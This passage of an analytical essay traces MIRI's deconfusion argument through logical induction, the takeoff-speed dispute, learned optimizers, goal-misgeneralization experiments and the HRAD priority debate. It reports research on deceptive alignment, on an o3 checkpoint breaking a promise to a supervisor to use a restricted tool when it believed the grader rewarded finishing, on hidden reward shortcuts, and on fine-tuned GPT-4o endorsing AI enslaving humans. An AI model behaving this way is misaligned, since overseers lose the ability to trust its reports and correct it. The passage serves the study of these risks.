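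So the theory doesn't determine the probabilities for the 87,653rd digit of π on any particular day. You could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion, because a trader could make only a limited profit from them.

Logical induction excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. He didn't claim that machine learning researchers were using it, and he didn't think they should be. He called the result a clue about why people say "probably" in mathematics, not a full answer. That seems fair. Researchers now have a precise standard to argue about and know one way to keep self-reference from causing paradoxes.

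Several gaps remained in 2016. You can't make a logical inductor focus on one question, because it has no way to choose what to work on next. It finds new theories only by trying every possible pattern, which explains little about how a scientist finds a good theory.

Another gap is that logical induction clarified what an agent should believe about mathematics but didn't explain how it should make decisions. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, assuming it false led to a contradiction, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. An agent has the same difficulty when it considers an action that its own program rules out, like the robot that already knows which banknote it will take. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor might have reasonable beliefs about such cases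 before a proof comes out, but they couldn't guarantee it.

Soares compared Faraday's journals with Maxwell's equations to explain why MIRI wasn't trying harder to spread its ideas. In that comparison, logical induction is closer to the journals. He wrote that it wasn't very useful to the average machine learning researcher, and that MIRI's current research was at best rambling, as Faraday's notes had been. I think he undersold the paper, which is much more precise than a notebook. But it hadn't given a large number of people something to use, as Maxwell's equations did for physicists.

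Logical induction mostly supports the part of the argument that says deliberate work can improve a confused concept. It doesn't show that the improved concept helps anyone aim an AI, though Garrabrant and colleagues hoped it would. They expected that developers could more easily make a system reliable if they could relate its shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well. They also pointed out that some successful machine learning methods use the same basic idea as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is as impractical as logical induction. But they left the question of whether logical induction could also inspire useful methods to future experiments.

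### Where takeoff speed could enter

Soares never mentioned takeoff speed in the update, though he did discuss timelines. He wrote that haste was essential, that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that the speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of them. None of the numbered premises becomes false if takeoff lasts ten years.

The reason to study logical induction doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either, and in one respect the result is poorly suited to one. Someone who expects a single chance to get AI right wants a guarantee that applies the first time. A logical inductor is guaranteed only to stop making exploitable mistakes eventually, after any number of early errors. The result is easier to understand as an attempt to find out what good reasoning is.

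Takeoff speed does affect how well two of the premises hold up. The first is that present concepts aren't precise enough. Astronomers who used the old calculus could check their predictions against the sky, and a slow takeoff would similarly give developers years of increasingly capable systems on which to find out where their concepts go wrong. They might then learn to aim well enough without ever being able to define "aiming." The second premise is the single-shot framing, which Soares's wording suggests when he writes of ensuring that "the first highly capable optimizers" are ones that people know how to aim. In a slow takeoff, that framing needs an argument that lessons from weak systems won't carry over to stronger ones, and the update contains very little of one.

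Takeoff speed also matters to the unstated premise that better concepts won't arrive in time by themselves. In a slow takeoff, visible problems could attract thousands of new researchers. Soares believed that deconfusion is probably serial, meaning that people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. This partly answers the objection, though he said it for another purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory needs eight insights, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years, so the whole series takes 16 years. If a five-year takeoff begins before anyone has started, even ten times as many researchers won't finish in time, because they can't work on the eighth insight until somebody has the seventh. If the insights were independent, eight teams could finish in two years.

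This is the update's strongest reason for starting early even if takeoff is slow, and it would answer the objection that researchers can wait for a warning and then hurry. But Soares stated it as a belief without arguing for it, and a larger field might shorten each step. MIRI's own progress was uneven. In its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), which scores progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), the area that includes logical uncertainty got a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017.

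A slow takeoff would help the work in another respect. Soares thought 2018 was an unusually good time to look for a theory of alignment because researchers could develop it "in dialog with practical AI methods that are beginning to work." MIRI's new projects included writing software to test its researchers' intuitions. If contact with working systems produces better ideas, several years with nearly superhuman systems should produce more of them than a few weeks would. By the same reasoning, some of the theory might be easier to develop later.

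### The charge about timing

The update appeared nine months after a burst of public argument about takeoff. On February 23, 2018, the research group AI Impacts published the page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures the jump by how many years of ordinary progress it would equal. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, but called the topic controversial and considered the question open.

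The next day, Katja Grace explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace 2018) why AI Impacts had collected those arguments. She wrote that people had been accumulating them for years without changing each other's minds much. She thought AI could take over the world without a sudden jump, but that this was less likely. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* came out the same day. At least one reader of the LessWrong version of Grace's post later reported moving strongly toward expecting continuous progress, though from a position of ignorance.

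Anyone who already suspected MIRI of changing its story could cite these dates as evidence. Its old argument used rapid self-improvement, an idea prominent people had just publicly attacked, and by the end of the year MIRI was promoting an argument that didn't include it.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) is the best-known history of such changes. In it, Tom Adamczewski argues that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuous jump in AI's abilities. Without one, it is harder to argue that a single system will gain a decisive advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, or that an AI will hide its goals until it is too late. Christiano and Grace later argued that AI could still go badly without a jump, because widely used AI with the wrong goals would gradually push human values aside. Others worried about misuse or war. Adamczewski noted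 that the newer arguments were less detailed, and asked people to make clear which ones actually motivated them.

Adamczewski's history is awkward for Soares, who had used Bostrom's book as the example of how much clearer people had become about AI risk. If Adamczewski is right, the book explains the danger clearly but relies on a disputed premise about speed. The deconfusion argument doesn't depend on that premise, since Soares mentioned the book only as an illustration. But the example shows that people can understand a subject well enough to stop talking nonsense about it and still be wrong about what will happen.

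The summary of Adamczewski's essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, doesn't mention deconfusion. The change it describes is mostly in who was making the arguments, rather than in one group's reasons. One commenter there suggested that people with other worries about AI had been around all along and that the community had widened to include them. Most of the twelve comments under Bensinger's link to the update are about secrecy and focus, and none mentions takeoff speed or calls deconfusion a late excuse. So these discussions contain a general claim that arguments for AI risk shifted, but nobody in them accuses MIRI of inventing deconfusion to escape the dispute over takeoff.

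The commenter who thought the community had widened came close to claiming the opposite, citing value stability and self-trust under self-modification as an early concern that "has nothing to do with sudden growth." The commenter is right that the problem doesn't logically depend on sudden growth, since the Löbian obstacle is the same however slowly an AI rewrites itself. But the claim goes too far as history, because rapid self-improvement was Yudkowsky's original reason for caring about the problem.

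If someone did make the charge, the older documents would be enough to rebut most of it. Yudkowsky's chess comparison dates from 2013, Soares's essay on method from 2015, and the logical induction paper, which includes the hope that theory would help developers understand practical systems, from 2016. Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading defender of fast takeoff, had not given up that view either. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage and rejected its central step, that an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would change the world almost as much. He asked where he could find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10 percent of Amazon's market value.

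The dates don't rule out a milder suspicion, that MIRI still believed in fast takeoff but found it convenient to recruit with an argument that didn't require it. The update was partly a hiring pitch, and a disputed premise would have weakened it. That Soares didn't mention takeoff doesn't settle this, because he might have left it out deliberately or thought it irrelevant. But he had also left it out of his 2015 essay, when he expected a fast takeoff, more than two years before Christiano and AI Impacts published their criticisms.

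## Learned optimizers: a concept that reached experiments

Garrabrant and colleagues left it to future experiments to show whether logical induction had practical uses. Garrabrant also worked on the idea of learned optimizers, which researchers used in experiments on ordinary machine learning systems within two years of the main paper on them. This idea is the best candidate for an example of conceptual work that proved useful before any takeoff, fast or slow.

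### From subsystems to learned optimizers

The idea belongs to subsystem alignment, one of the four problems of embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant thought designers could probably deal with subsystems they had planned, but not so easily with ones that turn up in a search. If a computer searches many programs for one that makes pizza well, it might select a program whose goal is to knead dough. The selected program's goal has to help with making pizza, but it can be a different goal.

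MIRI (2018) mentioned a forthcoming paper on the subject in its November fundraising appeal, and described several of its other recent results in agent foundations as small by comparison. The paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), appeared the following June, with Garrabrant as one of its five authors. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer.

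Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network, so the training process is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the "base optimizer" and call the score it optimizes the "base objective". If the trained network also searches, it is a learned optimizer with its own objective, which nobody wrote down.

Alignment can therefore fail in two ways. The base objective may not match what the programmers want, which is a failure of outer alignment, or the learned optimizer's objective may not match the base objective, which is a failure of inner alignment.

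Suppose programmers want an agent that finds its way to the door of a maze. They give it one point for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that looks for routes to doors gets a perfect score, and so does an agent that looks for routes to red things. Training selects agents by their scores, so it could produce either one. If the programmers then put both agents in a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the first walks to the door and the second takes the shortest route to the vase.

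The programmers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so they got outer alignment right, and the failure is entirely one of inner alignment. Testing the agent on another 10,000 mazes with red doors wouldn't have revealed the failure, but a single maze with a blue door might have. The second agent is still good at mazes, which makes this kind of failure more worrying than ordinary incompetence, because an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets lost.

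Sometimes the training environment contains the missing information, but training can't use it. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent gets its reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically to one that wants light, and training depends only on behavior.

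### When training would produce one

A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a few simple rules, so training doesn't have to produce one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more useful when an agent faces more varied situations, and they gave a simple model to explain why.

Suppose an agent will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different strategy. Training has a limited amount of optimization to spend, P, measured by how many times it can cut the remaining possibilities in half. It can spend f(x) of this on giving the agent the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself. It divides the rest among the N situations, as ready-made rules for each. The total optimization applied to any one situation is then

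(P − f(x))/N + x.

The x isn't divided by N because the agent can direct all of its searching at whatever situation it is in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 100 and f(x) is √x. With two kinds of situation, rules alone provide 50 units for each, and the best mixture of rules and search provides 50.5, so search hardly matters. With 20 kinds, rules alone provide 5 units for each, but putting all 100 units into search provides 10.

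Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes questionable assumptions. Their second argument doesn't depend on variety. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so a training process that favors simple solutions might produce a maze solver from a single maze. However, developers in 2019 usually used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favors ready-made rules. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since weakened that consideration.

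### Why its goal might be the wrong one

Evolution, which Soares had also used as an example, is the standard case of a base optimizer that produced learned optimizers with other goals. Plants spread their genes by following fixed rules, but people plan for things like food, company and comfort.

The analogy also suggests why training might favor such substitutes. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Wanting to avoid pain gives the child an immediate reason to be careful. Goals that usually correlate with the base objective can therefore greatly reduce how much a learned optimizer has to compute, and training may find them first.

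Hubinger and colleagues called the analogy "evocative" and didn't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. One difference is that early humans couldn't discover genes, so they could hardly have cared about them, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. The analogy is therefore poor evidence of how often machine learning will produce mismatched goals.

The most dangerous case is deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer understands that it is in training and scores well to avoid being changed. Demski and Garrabrant used a small example to explain why testing can't rule this out. Suppose you want a program that only prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can't read the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any function a computer can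 calculate. So in the worst case, no test of practical length could assure you that the program will never print 0.

None of this assumes a particular takeoff speed, though Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they offered theory instead of experiments. They also thought experiments would be hard to interpret, because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer or could see clearly enough inside a neural network to look for one.

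### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that difficulty by studying behavior. They looked for agents that kept their abilities in a new environment but pursued a different goal there, and called this goal misgeneralization. This can happen whether or not an agent searches internally.

Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles on the way.

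This could mean that the agent had learned to move right, or that it had learned to reach the wall at the end. The researchers tested this by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different goals, and neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

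Another agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. It earned a reward only for opening a chest. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a good strategy in the training mazes, where keys were scarce.

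The coin problem was easy to fix once someone knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

The problem is harder to notice from scores alone. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the original way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, but without the baseline, 59.13 percent would sound like partial success.

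These experiments settled one question from the 2019 paper by showing that giving an agent exactly the right reward doesn't guarantee that it will learn the right goal. They didn't settle whether trained networks become optimizers, because an agent can run to the right by following a simple rule. Langosco and colleagues wrote that they had not demonstrated that they do.

### Unintended aims in 2026

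Later experiments studied where unintended goals come from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 small agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in a maze. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it went to first.

Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. For each of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young used some of the agent's choices to give each object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. After the second stage of training, agents also kept some of their preferences from the first.

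A simplified version of Brown and Young's model illustrates their explanation. Suppose every color and shape starts with a value of zero, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features equally until they add up to 10. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 5 each. If the second stage rewards a red diamond, red already provides 5 of the 10, so training adds 2.5 each to red and diamond. Red ends up at 7.5 and diamond at 2.5, while cross stays at 5. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent will prefer the cross, even though its most recent training rewarded diamonds.

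This goes beyond the 2019 paper, which explained why an agent could learn a wrong goal but not how to predict which one. Prediction is still hard. Brown and Young's agents generally favored shape over color, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach yellow lines, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one kind of task.

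The study closest to the original worry is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It used a large language model to examine whether models learn to pursue whatever earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The paper uses the coin agent to introduce the problem. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader behaves just like one that cares about the developers' wishes, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

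The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy got documents implying the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

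A version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

The researchers needed two copies because the documents could affect a model in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promises more often, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. Comparing the copies removes much of that effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a simpler case in which a user asked for a random odd number. A stray piece of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

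These results show that training for ability can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts will score well. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, since it had safety training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a related result from four controlled environments, where language models learned hidden shortcuts and their normal scores sometimes stayed the same or improved.

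The distinction between inner and outer alignment applies less clearly to the o3 result than to the coin agent. If a model's goal is a high score for its own sake, that goal arguably matches the base objective, and the failure would be one of outer alignment because the score differs from what the developers want. If the model seeks a high score only to keep developers from changing its real goal, it is deceptively aligned. Højmark and colleagues deliberately used a measure that covers both cases, so their experiment doesn't show which one applies to o3.

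These experiments also have not tested the argument that varied training produces learned optimizers. The forum post *Physics of RL* makes a similar argument about reward-seeking, using a mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. But that is another toy model, and an AI system can seek reward without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

### Whether the experiments needed the concept

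Some of the experiments clearly came out of the conceptual work. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the 2019 paper and an essay published that year by its coauthor Vladimir Mikulik were perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between failing at a task and competently pursuing the wrong goal. They took the idea for one maze from Hubinger, who also advised on the project, and the keys and chests from Matthew Barnett, who had proposed them to show a learned optimizer with the wrong goal.

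On this reading, the concept was useful because experimenters learned from it what to look for. That answers part of Dewey's objection that failures in weaker systems would give warning. A warning helps only if somebody recognizes it, and people could easily have dismissed an agent that misses a coin as a bad player. The benefit also came while AI was improving gradually and researchers had plenty of systems to test.

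The vocabulary has since spread well beyond MIRI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin agent to explain how AI can become misaligned, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches students about inner alignment and learned optimizers. This is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped for in 2016, when he expected crisp statements of open problems to help future graduate students.

But experimenters might have found the problem anyway. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledged, Singh and others had observed in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better when trained on a substitute goal, and had also used the analogy with evolution. By 2018, medical researchers had found that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray. Given such examples, somebody would probably have moved the coin eventually. The concept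 seems to have made the experiments happen sooner, though it is hard to know by how many years.

Langosco and colleagues also criticized the concept itself, pointing out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a learned optimizer, and that a learned optimizer can have the right goal. They preferred a term that didn't depend on any notion of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this, since they were unsure whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for an AI to have a coherent goal. The definition is also hard to apply to current language models because researchers only partly understand how these models work inside. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that theories of inner alignment have been difficult to check from behavior alone.

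Langosco and colleagues mentioned the possible reply of defining learned optimization so broadly that it covers every agent pursuing the wrong goal. This would keep the term, but the 2019 arguments about when training produces learned optimizers are specifically about search, so they wouldn't support the broader definition. A better reply is that the useful part was the distinction between the goal people reward and the goal an AI learns, which doesn't require search. Experimenters kept that distinction and dropped the definition. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that even a wrong model is useful if it lets people say precisely what is wrong with it, and something like that happened here.

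The concept also left out an important failure. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers found no similar effect when the training examples included users asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching.

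Betley and colleagues hadn't expected this behavior. They described it as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and contrasted it with goal misgeneralization. So experimenters found a serious problem that theorists of learned optimizers hadn't predicted, and it doesn't look much like an agent searching for ways to reach the wrong goal.

There is little historical evidence that learned optimizers were a late substitute for fast takeoff. The 2019 paper came out after Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, but Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the idea to essays that Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote in 2016. Taylor's 2017 post on subsystem reasoning was another early version. Yudkowsky and Christiano, the best-known defenders of fast and slow takeoff respectively, were therefore both discussing the problem before their dispute became prominent in 2018, so agent foundations doesn't deserve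 all the credit for the idea.

Conceptual work can also weaken the case for AI risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help most AI systems reach their goals, they wouldn't necessarily pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad also argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to showing such an extreme goal. A model that breaks a promise to finish a coding task is certainly far from showing one.

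## The 2018 to 2022 dispute over what kind of theory is needed

The idea of a learned optimizer helped experimenters even though its definition was hard to apply. Critics doubted that MIRI's more abstract ideas could be useful unless they were much more exact. From 2018 to 2022, these critics and MIRI's defenders argued about how exact a theory of good reasoning could be, and how exact it had to be to make AI safe.

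### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on a wiki kept by the researcher Issa Rice. MIRI named deconfusion two months later. Ngo used the phrase for a mindset he distrusted, and he felt that his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about that mindset.

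Ngo explained the mindset by comparing two scientific concepts. Momentum has an exact definition, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Evolutionary fitness is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces. Biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can work it out from a short list of traits. A thick coat helps an animal in Norway but could kill it in the Sahara, so you would have to describe the whole organism and its environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness because it is messy in people, animals and neural networks.

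People can do things they didn't evolve to do, such as calculus, which is one reason to expect something simpler underneath. Ngo answered that animals can also thrive in new environments, and this doesn't give anyone a formula for fitness.

Ngo later decided that the real disagreement was about whether perfect rationality is a meaningful idea. Some of MIRI's work starts from perfect reasoners, such as AIXI. Ngo suspected that perfect rationality makes no more sense than a perfectly fit organism, which nobody can describe even though fitness is a useful concept. If so, studying perfect reasoners would reveal little about the AI that people will build.

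Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think the case for MIRI's research depended on rationality being like momentum. Biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness is hard to define precisely, and he thought people needed a similar theory of agents. He also saw MIRI's work as an attempt to move away from theories of perfect reasoners. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

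Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, pointed out that even momentum isn't well defined in some curved spacetimes, and physicists manage anyway. Kosoy compared a theory of intelligence to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Complexity theory doesn't produce programs, but it can give reasons not to expect a fast program that works in every case.

The question did matter for some people. Daniel Filan, who had interned at MIRI but didn't work there, expected a theory of rationality about as neat as electromagnetism. If he had expected one only as exact as political theories of liberalism, he would have been less interested in AIXI and more interested in deep learning experiments. Ngo has since come to largely accept the view he criticized.

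### Four cases for the same research

In a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), Rice tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. He and David Manheim later turned the post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), which distinguishes four cases for HRAD.

The incidental utility case is that the research produces something useful for safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail. This case is the easiest to defend because it doesn't rank HRAD above anything else, but for the same reason a funder can't use it to decide what to support first.

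Each of the other three cases includes the claims that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it.

The deconfusion argument for agent foundations research is that people need clearer concepts, whether or not those concepts ever lead to an exact theory. Rice and Manheim quote Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world." He worked on agent foundations anyway because he was still confused about agency, and AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" to him as long as he was.

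According to the precise specification case, researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its makers understand how it reasons. Yudkowsky once described the necessary mastery as the ability to build a complete rational agent "out of toothpicks and rubber bands."

The prediction case is that researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave, including a neural network that nobody understands.

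Rice and Manheim use logical notation for the difference between the last two. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict AI system x well enough to be satisfied with it. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system:

∃x P(x)

Prediction needs a theory that makes it true for all of them:

∀x P(x)

Meeting the first standard is like being able to design one safe bridge, while meeting the second is like being able to judge whether any given bridge is safe. The first is much easier to meet, but it helps only if people build the system that the theory describes. If a company builds general AI from neural networks before the theory is ready, understanding some other design won't make that AI safe.

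John Wentworth, who defended MIRI's use of unlimited computing power, was aiming for the second standard. He used "predict" to mean what statistical mechanics does for physics. Quantum mechanics determines in principle how a gas will behave, but nobody can follow every molecule, so physicists use statistical mechanics to calculate things like pressure. A similar theory of agents would let developers extract the few facts that matter from an AI's internal details, which they already have.

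Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had made the prediction case, although some critics seemed to think it was MIRI's view.

### How far an imprecise theory carries

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed objection. He argued that an imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away, but not two or more. People can build complicated things in layers because each layer almost always does what the next one expects. For example, a search engine depends on programming languages, which depend on machine code, which depends on logic gates, but the engineers who write the search engine never have to think about gates.

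For example, suppose an imprecise theory gives advice that is right 80 percent of the time, and that each further step is equally unreliable. After two steps, the advice is right 64 percent of the time. That might be enough for a business plan, but not for a technology that could kill everyone.

Shah thought HRAD needed at least two further steps: the theory had to change how people do machine learning, and the changed methods then had to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he predicted, with what he said was weak confidence, that MIRI would only ever have "relatively-imprecise theories." He accepted vague concepts in safety work on machine learning because they apply directly to existing systems.

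Filan replied that people do build on imprecise theories. Companies that take management advice become more productive, and the founders of the United States designed a government around ideas about liberty. Shah agreed, but said both examples were only one step from the theory.

Manheim doubted the definition of precision in a comment on riceissa's post, two years before he and Rice used it in their paper. He argued that even an exact theory loses accuracy when people apply it at a higher level, and that they need to be able to tell how much. Economists still use the false assumption that people are rational because they have some idea of how wrong it is. More realistic psychology is harder to use because nobody can say how its errors add up across a whole economy. If Manheim is right, a theory of agents could be quite inexact and still be worth building on, provided its errors are known.

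Shah conceded that clearing up the old reply "we could just unplug it," one of Soares's examples of deconfusion, was valuable progress, because the reply is about AI safety itself and so is only one step from the systems people build. His objection applies to work further from those systems, such as the Löbian obstacle and logical induction. By the same test, learned optimizers look like a good subject for conceptual research, since the idea is directly about what training produces.

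MIRI's Rob Bensinger thought that deconfusion and precise specification both roughly described the research. He expected mathematics to improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning too, partly by showing them that they had been using the wrong high-level concepts. This partly answers Shah, because a better informal concept could reach AI developers without anyone first turning a theorem into a training method, although someone would still have to show that the concept changes what developers do.

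Bensinger didn't think a theory that predicts arbitrary agents was achievable in the critical period when AGI is new. How long that period lasts depends partly on takeoff speed, so his doubt is stronger if takeoff is fast. Wentworth thought the prediction case was true and enough by itself to make this research the top priority, though he didn't think the priority depended on it. If he is right, one of Shah's two steps, changing machine learning first, is unnecessary, because a theory that covers every agent also covers the ones that machine learning produces.

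Demski had a different answer, which he took from computer security. To trust a system, engineers need an argument that it is secure, with only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and he didn't see how a theory so far from machine learning could supply them. Shah's point seems stronger for now, because logical induction has few assumptions but nobody has shown that a neural network satisfies them.

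### A formula without takeoff speed

Rice and Manheim combined the three stronger cases into one logical formula. With letters for its parts, the formula for HRAD being the priority is:

S and M and (I or (F and U) or A)

The letters stand for these claims:

- S: AI safety matters.
- M: safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed.
- I: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
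- F: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- U: people can use that theory to help align AGI.
- A: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behavior of arbitrary agents.

The three options in the brackets are deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. Incidental utility is missing because it doesn't claim that HRAD comes first.

Takeoff speed doesn't appear in the formula, and none of the claims about theory depends on it. For instance, whether an imprecise theory helps depends on Shah's objections, not on how quickly AI becomes superhuman. But takeoff speed can affect M, because a slow takeoff gives research on existing systems more chances to succeed, which makes M less likely to be true.

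Suppose that safety matters and that even an imprecise theory helps, but that no precise theory will ever exist. If M is true, the formula gives:

true and true and (true or (false and false) or false) = true

If M is false, it gives:

true and false and (true or (false and false) or false) = false

The four claims about theory can be true or false in 16 combinations. If S and M are both true, 13 of the 16 make HRAD the priority. If M is false, none of them does, whatever anyone proves about rationality. These are counts, not probabilities, but they show that MIRI could win the whole argument about momentum and fitness and still lose the argument about priority.

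Shah connected M to takeoff speed. Filan had cited doctors' advice not to take antibiotics unnecessarily as a practical use of evolutionary theory. Shah thought people would have discovered antibiotic resistance without the theory, but later and after more deaths. He concluded that imprecise theories can help when people need to get everything right the first time. He added that if AI improves in a sudden jump, the alternatives to MIRI's strategy look worse, because researchers can't gather as much evidence beforehand. He still wasn't convinced that MIRI's strategy was right.

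The antibiotics example also suggests that in a slow takeoff, deconfusion would still be useful but no longer indispensable. Knowing about evolution would still save lives, but people could learn the lesson without it. In Rice and Manheim's terms, the research would have incidental utility.

A slow takeoff doesn't make M false. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their goals until they can win might think that machine learning research will fail however many years it has. Demski relied on a similar view. He agreed with Shah that theory probably wouldn't be ready in time to affect real systems, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it. He therefore worked as if theory would be ready in time, and he also thought it was where he could contribute most. This reasoning makes sense for someone who is confident of M, but it gives someone who thinks M is as likely as not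 much less reason to work on theory.

The formula also makes M stricter than it needs to be. An anonymous commenter on Rice's post pointed out that aligning AI may take several kinds of research, that ordinary AI research will supply some of them, and that safety researchers should look for the smallest addition that completes the set. HRAD could be part of that addition even if machine learning research goes well. M would then only need to mean that machine learning research won't be enough by itself, which is easier to believe in a slow takeoff. But this version supports doing both kinds of research, and putting HRAD first would need a further argument. Rice and Manheim thought most people in the dispute already agreed that several approaches were worth pursuing.

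### A theorem about arbitrary agents

In 2020 the prediction case was mostly a hope. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since proved that no agent in a large class can become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works.

Their theorem is about an agent that receives a goal and then picks actions. It assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
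- the rules of the environment don't change;
- the agent can always see which state it is in, and has at least two actions to choose from;
- the agent doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The last assumption is only about the agent's competence. The theorem doesn't require the agent to plan, have consistent preferences, or have any particular design, so it covers agents whose internal workings nobody understands.

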